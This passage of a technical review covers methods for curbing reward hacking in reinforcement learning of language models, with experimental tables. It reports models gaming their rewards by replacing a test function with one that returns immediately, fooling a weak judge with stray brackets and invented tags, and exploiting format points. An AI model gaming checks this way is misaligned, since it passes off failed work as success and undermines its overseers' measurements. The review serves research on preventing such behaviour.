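Both penalties practically eliminated hacking, with the new penalty leaving one hack in 450 answers (0.2%). Under the programmer prompt, plain GRPO raised accuracy by 7.4 points. The model with the new penalty kept 6.2 points of this gain, while the one with the ordinary penalty kept only 2.7. When a system prompt explicitly forbade hacking, plain GRPO's hacking rate was still 53.6%, compared with 0.0% for both penalties.

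Inoculation did much worse. Hack rates under the four test prompts ranged from 23% to 45%, and accuracy was close to the starting model's or below it. Khalifa and colleagues found near-complete separation, but the two tests used different environments, models and instructions, so the cause of the difference is unclear. The low accuracy is less surprising, since the training prompt invited the model to hack instead of solving the problems. The comparison also put inoculation at a disadvantage because its main purpose is to limit how a behaviour spreads, and researchers have applied it in production training for that purpose. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) similarly describes it as cutting the link between behaviour in deployment and the faulty part of the training reward.

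The team also varied the weight of the new penalty, using 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 1. Even the smallest weight kept hacking at or below 0.7% under the four test prompts. Under the prompt that explains the loophole, hacking was 7.6% at that weight and declined as the weight rose. Larger weights mainly reduced accuracy. If the same holds for other loopholes, a developer could start with a small weight without knowing the exact hack rate.

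### How much of the accuracy advantage is real?

The reduction in hacking is far too large to be chance, but the new penalty's advantage over the ordinary penalty is less certain. Under the programmer prompt, the advantage is 3.5 points, or about five of the 150 problems. Its standard error is about 2.4 points, given three runs per method and standard deviations of 3.8 and 1.8. The new penalty was also ahead by 3.1 to 5.3 points under the other three test prompts, which makes a real advantage more likely. But the four comparisons are not independent, because they use the same trained models and the same problems.

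The model also had little to learn in this experiment. The starting model solved 43.3% of the problems with no system prompt but only 38.0% with the programmer prompt. Much of the apparent gain from training may therefore be recovery of the accuracy lost by adding that prompt. With no system prompt, plain GRPO did not improve accuracy, and the new penalty improved it by only 1.8 points. A task on which ordinary training produces a large gain would better test whether the penalty preserves useful learning.

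The comparison may also be unfair to the ordinary penalty. The table includes it at only one weight, and two different penalties with the same weight aren't necessarily equally strong. The new penalty affects the graded answers only indirectly, through shared parameters, so it may restrain them less. If so, an ordinary penalty with a smaller weight might stop hacking with a similar loss of accuracy. Varying both weights and comparing the methods at equal accuracy would settle this.

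The hack rates of 0.0% also don't show that either penalty would stop hacking indefinitely. A hack earned 3 points more than a failed program, so at β = 0.05 the optimal policy under the ordinary penalty would multiply the odds of a hack against a failure by exp(60), or about 10²⁶, before GRPO rescales the rewards. That policy can't have a hack rate of 0.0%, so training probably never got close to it. In the earlier experiments with this environment, the model needed 80 to 100 steps to find the loophole. A penalty that delayed this by another 100 steps or so would look like complete prevention in a 200-step run.

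### Why hacking stopped under the training prompt

Surprisingly, the new penalty removed hacking even under the training prompt, where it doesn't apply. In supervised fine-tuning, the same idea left hacking under that prompt intact. Zhao and colleagues suggest the results differ because fine-tuning shows the model the hack directly, whereas in reinforcement learning the policy must first produce it by chance. If protecting the default persona makes hacks rarer under every prompt, the policy may seldom produce one for training to reinforce.

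The team did not test this hypothesis separately. They could have done so by counting hacks among the answers from the first 100 steps, with and without the penalty. The remaining hacks under the prompt that explains the loophole fit the hypothesis, because that prompt removes the need to discover the exploit. But they would also fit a simpler explanation, which is that the programmer prompt and the default come before the same kind of coding problem, so limiting how much the model changes under one may limit its change under the other nearly as much, whatever happens to its persona.

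If the hypothesis is right, the method should work best when the starting model almost never hacks, as was the case here. It would be less useful if the starting model already hacks, because the penalty would then keep the default behaviour close to hacking. The penalty might fail even for models like those that Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned on a few hacks. These models hardly ever hacked until reinforcement learning began, but they had already learned the exploit and so would need little luck to find it.

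The reinforcement-learning evidence for persona preservation also comes from a single loophole and one 4-billion-parameter model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* offers a second environment for the same model, in which part of the reward for medical conversations comes from flattering the user. Flattery would be a useful test because, unlike replacing a test function, it can appear in mild forms in a starting model's ordinary answers. A penalty for moving away from those answers might then do little to discourage it.

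## Can training be steered to where the proxy is accurate?

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, but that distance is only a rough guide to whether the proxy is still accurate for the policy's current answers. Ackermann and colleagues try to target accuracy more directly, without limiting the distance. They argue that hacking often means climbing a narrow peak in the proxy, where a slight change to the policy would lose much of the reward. Their method, gradient regularisation, trains the policy to settle on broad peaks instead.

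### An objective that includes accuracy

Ideally, training would maximise

E[r(x, y)] − γ · L_BT

where L_BT is the reward model's Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of the policy's current answers. For each pair, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the answer people preferred. It is 0.13 if that probability was 88% and 2.1 if it was 12%. The number γ sets how much accuracy counts. Measuring this loss would take new human comparisons throughout training, and developers use a reward model precisely to avoid that cost. Ackermann and colleagues therefore replace the loss with something that training can compute:

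J − γ · ‖∇J‖²

Here J is the average proxy reward, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, and the double bars stand for length. Their argument for the replacement has three steps.

A gradient penalty favours flat maxima. The gradient is zero at the top of every smooth peak, sharp or broad, but noisy training steps mean the parameters are rarely exactly at the top. If a peak has curvature c, the slope at distance d from the top is c · d and the penalty is proportional to c²d². At d = 0.1, c²d² is 0.01 when c = 1 and 100 when c = 100. The penalised objective is therefore much lower on average around a sharp peak than around a broad peak of the same height.

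Flat maxima make similar answers score alike. The proof treats an answer as a point in a continuous space and the policy as a normal distribution around a mean answer, so a small change in the parameters shifts the mean. If no small shift loses much reward, the proxy must be nearly level around the mean. Suppose that the proxy's slope at the mean is at most G and changes by at most b per unit of distance. Two answers within a distance δ of each other can then differ in score by more than K only if at least one of them lies further from the mean than

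(K/δ − G) / b

A flatter maximum has a smaller G, so such pairs occur only further out, where the policy seldom goes.

If the true reward is smooth, sharp differences between similar answers are proxy errors. Let the true reward change by at most L per unit of distance, so that two answers within δ of each other differ in true reward by at most Lδ. When the proxy separates them by more than some K above Lδ, it must be wrong about the pair. If the policy produces such pairs with probability P, then

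excess loss ≥ 2 · (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · P

where σ is the function that turns a score difference into a preference probability, and the excess is measured against the loss of a perfect reward model. With K = 3 and Lδ = 0.5, the reward model is at least 95% confident about a pair on which people would split no more unevenly than 62 to 38. If a tenth of pairs are like this, the excess loss is at least 0.022. Guessing gives a total loss of 0.69, so the guarantee is modest.

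The reasoning shows that sharpness implies error, but a flat proxy can still be inaccurate. One that gave every answer the same score would be perfectly flat and useless. The assumptions also fit language poorly, as Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge, because text is discrete and has no obvious measure of distance. They suggest measuring distance by similarity in meaning. But in mathematics, a solution with one wrong digit is very close in meaning to the correct one and has no value, so smoothness is most doubtful on the tasks where answers are easiest to check.

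The argument suits images better, since changing a pixel slightly produces a nearby image. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) similarly argues that reward models for images have sharp surfaces, which lead training towards hacks. It therefore trains the image generator on gradients from a flattened version of the reward model.

### Estimating the penalty

The gradient of the penalty depends on second derivatives, and a model with a billion parameters has about 10¹⁸ of them. Ackermann and colleagues avoid computing them by comparing two ordinary gradients of the loss, which is the negative of J.

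1. Compute the gradient g₁ at the current parameters.
2. Move the parameters temporarily by ε · g₁, which lowers the reward slightly, and compute the gradient g₂ there.
3. Return to the original parameters and update them with g₁ + γ · (g₂ − g₁)/ε.

The difference between the gradients, divided by ε, approximates half the gradient of the squared gradient norm, and γ absorbs the factor of two. Where the slope hardly changes, g₂ is close to g₁ and the update is nearly the same as the ordinary one.

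In the mathematics experiments, γ and ε were both 0.001, so the formula in step 3 reduces to g₂, and the policy follows the gradient from the displaced point. This is close to sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an older method from supervised learning that uses a displacement of fixed length.

The extra gradient adds little computing time because it reuses answers the policy has already generated. On eight GPUs, generating the answers for one step took 7.4 seconds on average. The update took 60 milliseconds without the penalty and 150 with it, so the step became about 1% longer. Strictly, the displaced policy should generate its own answers, which would almost double the running time. In a test with Pythia 1B, a small open model, reusing answers gave a best win rate of 58.4%, compared with 53.0% for generating new ones and 54.6% for reweighting the old ones. Each setting had only one run.

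### Moving the reference model

Before adding an explicit penalty, Ackermann and colleagues tested the idea indirectly with reference resets. Training uses an ordinary KL penalty, but a copy of the current policy replaces the reference model about every 200 steps. The policy can then move any distance from the original model over successive resets.

At first sight, this only weakens the penalty. Each stage multiplies the optimal policy's probabilities by exp(r/β) and rescales them, so after k stages

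π_k(y | x) ∝ π_start(y | x) · exp(k · r(x, y)/β)

Training in k stages with coefficient β, resetting the reference between stages, has the same optimum as a single run with coefficient β/k. Five stages at β = 0.3 should therefore lead to the same policy as one long run at β = 0.06. With Pythia 1B, the proxy scores of two such runs were similar after 1,200 steps, but the gold score was much higher with resets. No constant β matched the resets, and neither did lowering β stage by stage while keeping the original reference. The result must therefore depend on the path of training as well as its optimum.

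Ackermann and colleagues propose that training in finite steps already acts somewhat like a gradient penalty, mainly after the reward has stopped rising. In each stage of their runs, the gradient norm jumped and later fell. Sharpness, measured as the largest drop in proxy reward under 32 random changes to the parameters, fell with it. So did the reward model's loss on the policy's current answers, as labeled by a gold model. If this explanation is right, each reset starts the next stage from a policy whose answers the reward model scores more accurately. Longer stages gave better results, as the explanation predicts, but took more compute.

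The main test used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with human-written summaries. A gold reward model with 8 billion parameters labelled the training comparisons and later judged whether the policy's summary beat the human one. The table gives win rates in percent.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
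| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

Resets added 8 to 16 points for three models and nothing for the fourth, which already did well with a fixed reference. They also made little difference to direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that this is because, without a reward model, there are no sharp peaks to exploit.

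The benefit of resets is clearer than the reason for it. The gradient, the sharpness and the reward model's loss could all fall because the policy is stabilising, without one causing another. The loss also depends on how easy the policy's answers are to rank, so it can fall even if the reward model's errors stay the same. *Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the earlier version of the paper, presented implicit gradient regularisation in its abstract as the way resets work. The later abstract reports only that resets find flatter regions where the reward is more accurate, and the new title uses "mitigates" instead of "prevents".

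The explicit gradient penalty did not do as well on this task either. Its best win rate with Pythia 1B was 58.4%, from the test of reused answers, compared with 62.2% for an ordinary KL penalty. The two sets of runs may have differed in other settings, so the comparison is not clean, but it suggests that resets have an effect that a gradient penalty alone does not.

### Results with a reward model

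The explicit penalty did better on AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions for an assistant. GPT-4.1 Nano compared pairs of answers from the starting model. The reward model for the 3-billion-parameter policy learned from 43,008 of these comparisons, and those for the smaller policies learned from twice as many. GPT-4.1 Nano then judged the trained policy's answers against reference answers. The runs with gradient regularisation had no KL penalty. The table gives win rates in percent.

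| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| No penalty | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| Reference resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty by 6.4 points on the largest model and by less than two points at the other sizes. Extra tuning doesn't explain the 6.4-point gap, because at that size the researchers tried only one strength of gradient regularisation and two of the KL penalty.

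They repeated the procedure for the 1.5-billion-parameter model twice more, with a new starting policy and a new reward model each time. Across the three versions, gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty by 3.2, 1.6 and 1.7 points. Reference resets were the best method in the version with the most accurate reward model (42.4%, against 40.2% for gradient regularisation) and the worst in the other two. Gradient regularisation may therefore help most when the reward model is poor, but this is based on only three versions.

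The same GPT model supplied the training labels and the final judgments, so the win rates can't show that model's biases. The experimenters capped answers at 106 tokens, so a bias towards long answers could not have affected the results much.

In another experiment, with a strong gradient penalty, the reward model's loss on a small Qwen policy's summaries fell below its value at the start of training. Neither the KL penalty nor reference resets did this. A KL penalty can at best keep the policy where the reward model learned its task, but here the policy seems to have moved somewhere the reward model predicts better. The caveat about answers that are easier to rank applies here too.

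### Results on mathematics

The mathematics experiments give the clearest evidence because an exact check of the final answer measures true accuracy. Ackermann and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. One version of the reward used the exact check for correctness. The other used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge, which received the correct solution and gave a score from 1 to 5. The table shows percent accuracy on new problems, with standard deviations over three runs where available.

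| Training | Exact check, 0.5B | Exact check, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 ± 0.3 | 72.9 | 20.7 ± 3.8 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 ± 1.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 ± 1.7 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2 ± 1.0 | 75.7 | 41.0 ± 2.8 | 67.8 |

Without a penalty, the smaller model learned to fool the judge with surplus brackets and invented HTML tags, and its gradient norm grew as the hacking began. The larger model's accuracy fell almost to zero. When trained with the exact check and no penalty, the larger model gained 35 points, which is the best baseline for judging how much learning each penalty preserved. With the weak judge, it gained 30 points under gradient regularisation and 18 under the KL penalty.

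A better judge is another way to reduce hacking. The smaller policy reached about the same accuracy with gradient regularisation and the 1.5-billion-parameter judge as with no penalty and a stronger 4-billion-parameter judge. The two runs took 84 and 88 minutes, so regularisation saved little time here.

Policies could also exploit the reward with the exact check, because correctness was only part of it. A correct answer earned up to 2 points and following the required format earned up to 3, so a perfectly formatted wrong answer could get 3 of the 5 points. Without a penalty, the smaller policy followed the format more closely but solved fewer problems. Gradient regularisation slightly lowered its format reward and raised its accuracy by 4 percentage points.

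These comparisons somewhat disadvantage the KL penalty. On GSM8K, the researchers tested it only at the weight used in the earlier experiments, and with a lower learning rate than gradient regularisation. They did not tune the strength of the gradient penalty either, but they tried two learning rates for it. A better KL weight might narrow the larger model's 12-point gap, which is also based on only one run per method. The smaller model's 17-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because results varied little across the three runs.

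On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model started at 46.3% accuracy. Training raised this to 54.8% without a penalty and 57.6% with gradient regularisation. Ackermann and colleagues then grouped the test questions by how well the starting model did on questions of the same category and level. The table shows how each group's accuracy changed between steps 250 and 1,000.

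| Starting accuracy | No penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 15.2 → 14.3 | 15.4 → 16.2 |
| 20–40% | 39.0 → 37.6 | 39.8 → 41.8 |
| 40–60% | 57.7 → 56.2 | 57.9 → 58.7 |
| 60–80% | 76.2 → 73.9 | 75.7 → 76.5 |
| Above 80% | 87.0 → 87.9 | 87.9 → 89.2 |

They conclude that unpenalised training concentrates on easy questions at the expense of hard ones, and they count this as a form of hacking. The figures only partly support this. The easiest group improved while the others declined, but the second-easiest group declined most, by 2.3 points, and the hardest declined least. A general deterioration late in training would fit the figures about as well. Gradient regularisation improved every group.

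### Hacks on a plateau

Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method might favour a flat maximum where the proxy is inaccurate, and that the gradient's length would then wrongly suggest the proxy is accurate. They saw no such case in their experiments and know of no proxy with such a maximum.

In the LeetCode environment, the hack may lie on a plateau where similar programs earn the same reward. A program that replaces run_tests() with a function that returns immediately will pass almost whatever the rest of its code does. A correct program is more fragile, since one wrong index can make it fail. Brackets and invented tags that confuse a small judge may depend much more on exact wording, which would explain why gradient regularisation worked so well against them. Moya and colleagues saw flat hacks cause problems in a small simulated task, where the probability of hacks grew under gradient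 regularisation.

Another risk is that SAM may lower accuracy on a single attempt. *Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) added SAM to GRPO because ordinary RLVR tends to concentrate on a few frequent solutions and lose the rarer correct ones. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the chance of solving a competition problem at least once in 256 attempts rose from 64.8% to 67.3%, while single-attempt accuracy went from 15.6% to 15.2%. The 95% intervals for the 256-attempt figures overlap, but most of the other models and training algorithms showed a similar gain. The gap in single-attempt accuracy was larger in a test on Python problems, where ordinary GRPO raised it from 42.3% to 56.7% and the version with SAM reached only 54.5%.

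Kim and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, seeking flatness slows the growth of frequent accepted answers relative to rare ones. They did not study hacking, but they count any answer that the verifier accepts as correct, so the same effect would help a rare hack survive. In Moya and colleagues' simplest policy, plain training already lowers the share of a hack that starts out rarer than the correct answer, and a method that protects rare answers would weaken this correction. Such a method would help only when hacks are already more common than correct answers.

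### Keeping updates in trusted directions

A flatness penalty depends on how steep the reward is, whichever way the policy is moving. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) restrict the direction of movement instead in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, which they present as a preliminary study.

Deng and colleagues start from an observation about how training changes a model's weight matrices. Singular value decomposition splits the total change in a matrix into a sum of simple changes, ordered by size. Each one responds to one pattern in the layer's input and adds one pattern to its output. The researchers compared the output pattern of the largest change at step 20 with the one at step 80, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The similarity averaged about 0.8 for almost every type of matrix in a run without hacking. It was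 about 0.2 lower in a run with hacking, and fell below 0.1 in some layers.

This doesn't show that a change of direction causes hacking. Without a defence, the policy learned the hack within about 50 training steps, so the comparison spans its switch from one behaviour to another, when some change of direction is expected. But the method only requires that learning the task and learning the hack push the weights in different directions. The method has three steps.

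1. Fine-tune the model briefly on clean supervised data and record the change in each weight matrix.
2. Decompose this change and keep the K largest output patterns, u₁ to u_K, with their sizes σ₁ to σ_K.
3. During reinforcement learning, replace the gradient G of each matrix with its part along these patterns, weighted by size:

G_trusted = Σᵢ (σᵢ / Σⱼ σⱼ) · uᵢ uᵢᵀ G

Suppose a layer has two outputs, K is 1, and the clean data changed only the first output. If the reward's gradient would now move the outputs by 0.3 and 0.9, training keeps the 0.3 and discards the 0.9. This layer's updates therefore reinforce neither hacks nor legitimate skills that depend on the second output. A larger K blocks less of both.

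Deng and colleagues tested the method with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole. They measured the true reward on versions of the problems without the loophole. All runs used a very small KL penalty.

| Training | Peak true reward | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added method | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
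| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Trusted directions, K = 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Trusted directions, K = 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Trusted directions, K = 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

An epoch is one pass through the 24,379 training problems. Gradient regularisation and SAM delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, whereas the trusted directions kept the true reward close to its peak. Gradient regularisation did much worse here than in Ackermann and colleagues' own experiments. A loophole that works on every problem may be the kind of flat hack that gradient regularisation can't detect. The settings may also have been unfavourable, since the learning rate was twice theirs and the paper doesn't describe any tuning of the baselines.

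The table also makes the trusted directions look more durable than they were. Its last column shows results at two epochs, which is probably about 190 steps given the reported batch size. Hacking began in the runs with K = 5 and K = 10 soon after, at about step 200. Only the run with K = 1 went 400 steps without hacking taking over. Peak rewards differ by at most 0.036, which is too little to interpret without repeated runs, and the paper doesn't report any.

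The new method also has clean examples of how to do the task, which the other methods in the comparison lack. A fairer test would let those methods use the same examples, for instance in an additional supervised loss. If the examples contain a few unnoticed hacks, as the fine-tuning set in Khalifa and colleagues' number game does, the directions taken from them might include the one that leads to the exploit.

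## Can the reward be changed so that extreme scores count for less?

The methods described so far restrict how the policy can change. A developer can instead modify the proxy's scores before the policy trains on them. The simplest way is to compress high scores, on the assumption that a reward model is least reliable where its scores are extreme.

### Bounded and centred rewards

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, call their version Preference as Reward. The starting model also answers each prompt, the reward model scores both answers, and the policy trains on

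r_RL = σ(r − r_ref), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here r is the score of the policy's answer and r_ref is the score of the starting model's answer. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, so the new reward is the probability, according to the reward model, that a judge would prefer the policy's answer. The table shows how the formula changes three raw scores.

| Raw score r | Reward if r_ref = 0 | Reward if r_ref = 2 |
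|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.953 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.9997 |

With a reference score of 0, raising the score from 2 to 5 adds 0.11 to the reward, while raising it from 5 to 10 adds only 0.007. A policy that doubles an already high score therefore gains almost no extra reward.

Subtracting the reference score starts the policy on the steep part of the sigmoid, because its first answers score about as well as the starting model's. Without the subtraction, a reward model that gives ordinary answers a score of 8 would put every answer on the flat part, and the policy would learn very slowly. In the experiments, the sigmoid without the subtraction did much worse, and one reference answer per prompt worked about as well as ten.

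The curve preserves the order of answers, so a hack that outscored a correct answer still does, but by less. Take the earlier example, in which correct answers, hacks and other wrong answers score 2, 5 and 0. If the reference answer scores 0, the new rewards are 0.88, 0.99 and 0.50. The hack's lead over a correct answer falls from 3 to 0.11, while the correct answer's lead over a wrong one falls from 2 to 0.38. With the raw scores, no setting of the KL penalty gave more than 42.6% correct answers. With the compressed scores, the optimal policy at β = 0.09 gives 81% correct answers and 14% hacks. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.02, it still hacks 93% of the time.

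### How well compression worked

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm for RLHF. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict an answer's reward, and compares the actual reward with that prediction. The table gives the length-adjusted percentage of prompts on which a DeepSeek judge preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

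| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1 |
| Divided by the running standard deviation, after subtracting the running mean | 0.03 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation either side of the running mean | 0.0 |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid, with a high reference score | 47.6 |
| Score from one model that averages the weights of five reward models | 60.7 |
| Rescaled to run from 0 to 1 between the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0 |
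| Preference as Reward | 70.8 |

Clipping probably failed, even though it also bounds the reward, because its upper bound rises with the running mean of the policy's scores. A fixed upper bound did reduce hacking in a separate test.

Plain rescaling also helped, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from making the reward smaller relative to the KL penalty. Dividing every score by the range of scores shrinks high and low scores by the same factor, which has roughly the same effect as raising the KL coefficient β. The runs in the table used a very small coefficient of 0.005, and the researchers found that raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate. The table includes no run with a well-tuned KL penalty, so it doesn't establish how much the sigmoid adds to one. The sigmoid's gains did last longer than those of plain rescaling, whose win rate fell when training continued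 for a second pass through the data.

The method assumes that the reward model's errors occur mostly at high scores. Fu and colleagues tested this by comparing the reward model's preference probability with the judge's verdicts. The two rose together up to a probability of about 0.8, a lead of 1.4 points over the reference answer, and the relation weakened beyond that. The method would not protect against an overrated answer with an average score.

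Results on a second dataset varied with the model and the algorithm. Under PPO, the raw score led to hacking and then collapse in Gemma2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, while the compressed score kept both stable. Under GRPO, which has no critic, the benefit was smaller. Llama 3.1 8B's win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with the raw score and ended near 62% with the compressed one. With Qwen3-4B, which showed no sustained hacking, the raw score did slightly better (84% against 81%). The smaller benefit under GRPO fits the researchers' view that much of the method's benefit comes from stabilizing the critic, which struggles to predict very large rewards. They also report that the method barely improved a run's best checkpoint. It mainly makes good performance last longer, so a developer is less likely to stop training at the wrong moment.

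Reshaping the reward doesn't help with a yes/no verifier. The verifier gives a hack that passes the same score as a correct answer, so any curve applied to that score gives them the same reward. In the original GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation, the advantages don't change as long as acceptance still earns more than rejection.

### Several reward models

Compression treats all high scores with the same suspicion. An ensemble of reward models offers a way to tell them apart, since answers that one model overrates may get ordinary scores from the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining k scores:

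mean: (1/k) · Σ Rᵢ

worst case: min Rᵢ

uncertainty-weighted: mean − λ · variance

The second and third rules are pessimistic because they score an answer below its average when the models disagree. The table applies all three rules to invented scores from five models, with λ = 0.5.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
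| Hack that fools one model | 1, 1, 1, 1, 11 | 3.0 | 1.0 | −5.0 |
| Hack that fools all five | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Averaging still ranks the hack with a spuriously high score from one model above the good answer, while both pessimistic rules rank it below. None of the rules screens out the hack with spuriously high scores from all five models.

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and mislabeled a quarter of the training data to imitate disagreement among people. Their five 44-million-parameter proxies shared the same data and pretrained network, and differed only in the random seed, which set the scoring layer's initial weights and the order of the data. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the pessimistic rules kept the gold score from ever falling, and it ended about 75% above the average for a single reward model. When the proxies'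 scores were averaged instead, the gold score eventually declined.

The pessimistic rules were less effective in reinforcement learning. With PPO and no KL penalty, they reduced the decline in gold score but did not stop it. With the ensemble, adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped the decline without noticeably limiting the gold score. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, 20 times as large, which limited the gold score considerably.

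### Errors that every member shares

Experiments with a gold model overstate how well ensembles work because the experiments leave out biases in the labels. Every ensemble member learns such a bias from the same comparisons, so the bias doesn't make their scores differ.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) compares two ways of varying the members of a reward model ensemble. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately performed better than ensembles whose members shared a pretrained network and differed only in fine-tuning seed. Both did better than single reward models. But even the separately pretrained ensembles did not eliminate hacking, because all their members made similar errors on some kinds of answer.

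Later work has mostly confirmed this limit. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that using different seeds or different models doesn't guarantee different errors on the answers that optimisation reaches. In one of those studies, an ensemble's uncertainty estimate was only weakly related to its actual error, partly because its members all came from the same language model.

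*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used evaluators from four model families: Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral. The reward for a solution was the average log-probability they gave to the answer "Yes" when asked to evaluate it. The reward curve was smoother than with one evaluator. Accuracy on school mathematics problems rose at first, then fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising, which shows that mixing model families does not by itself prevent reward hacking. The experiment was not a strict test of pessimism, because it used the mean, which fails when one member is badly wrong. One of the four evaluators was also the policy itself, so its judgments changed during training.

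Running several reward models also takes more compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists variants that need less, including a single network with several scoring layers and ensembles whose members differ only in small add-on weight matrices. Averaging the weights of several reward models, as in the comparison by Fu and colleagues, leaves one model to run but removes the disagreement that a pessimistic rule depends on.

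### One formula for three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the three rules from a single expression. They treat the reward of an answer as a probability distribution and show that, under a KL penalty with coefficient β, a pessimistic policy should train on

r_eff = −β · log E[exp(−r/β)]

where the average runs over that distribution. An ensemble supplies a rough version of it, with one score per member. For the hack that fools one model of five (scores 1, 1, 1, 1 and 11), the formula gives 2.92 at β = 100, 2.35 at β = 10, 1.22 at β = 1 and 1.02 at β = 0.1. With a large β it approaches the mean of 3, and with a small β it approaches the lowest score. A weaker KL penalty therefore calls for more pessimism, which makes sense because the policy is then freer to exploit errors.

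The uncertainty-weighted rule comes from expanding the formula in powers of 1/β and keeping two terms:

r_eff ≈ mean − variance / (2β)

This is exact if the scores follow a normal distribution, but it can be far off when one of five scores is an extreme outlier. At β = 1, where the rule's λ is 0.5, it gives the hack −5, although no reward model scored it below 1 and the full formula gives 1.22. The rule would penalize a good answer just as severely if one model overrated it. For the hack that all five models overrate, the formula gives 5 at every β, because combining the scores can't reveal an error that all the models share.

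Pessimism can help with yes/no verifiers only if a developer has more than one, because it relies on disagreement between them. The worst-case rule then rewards an answer only if every verifier accepts it. A program that passes one test suite by exploiting a gap gets no reward if a second suite lacks that gap. However, the rule also rejects more correct answers. If each of three verifiers independently rejects 10% of correct answers, the rule rejects 27% of them.

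### A reward model with a bottleneck

An ensemble looks for errors in the final scores. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, try to keep misleading features out of the score in the first place. Their reward model, InfoRM, first compresses the prompt and answer into a short list of numbers, S, and computes the score from S alone. With X for the answers in a comparison and Y for the label that records which one people chose, the training objective is

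I(S; Y) − κ · I(X; S | Y)

The symbol I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The first term rewards information in S that predicts the choice, and the second penalizes, with weight κ, any other information S retains about the answers.

Neither term can be computed directly, so training uses a bound. For each number in S, the network outputs a mean m and a standard deviation v, and draws the number at random from that normal distribution. The first term becomes the ordinary Bradley-Terry objective. The second becomes the KL divergence between the drawn distribution and a standard normal one, which for a single number is

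½ · (m² + v² − 1 − log v²)

A number with m = 0 and v = 1 carries no information about the answer, and its penalty is 0. With m = 2 and v = 0.5, the number carries a fairly clear signal and the penalty is 2.3. The network therefore keeps a feature only if it improves the prediction of people's choices by more than the penalty it adds.

This works against features that have little to do with preference. It is less clear that it works against the most harmful ones, such as length, which often predicts the labels and takes very little information to encode. Still, policies trained with InfoRM wrote noticeably shorter answers than those trained with an ordinary reward model, so InfoRM seems to have removed some length bias. It was about as accurate as an ordinary reward model on comparisons like those in its training data, and 1 to 4 points more accurate on RewardBench, a separate benchmark for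 reward models.

### Hacks as outliers

The compressed list can also help detect hacks. Miao and colleagues plotted answers by their values of S and found that the starting model's answers and most of the trained policy's answers formed a compact cloud. Answers that GPT-4 had marked as hacks, because they were overcautious, off the point, or long and repetitive, lay far outside it. In an ordinary reward model's internal representation, outliers were not reliably hacks.

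They measure the distance from the cloud as

D = √[(s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)]

where s is the compressed answer, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the starting model's answers. This is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation relative to the normal spread in its direction. Suppose S has two uncorrelated numbers, one with a standard deviation of 2 among the starting model's answers and the other with 0.1. An answer that differs from the mean by 1 in the first number has a distance of 0.5, and one that differs by 1 in the second has a distance of 10. Ordinary distance would treat them alike, and in the researchers' comparison it failed to separate the hacks.

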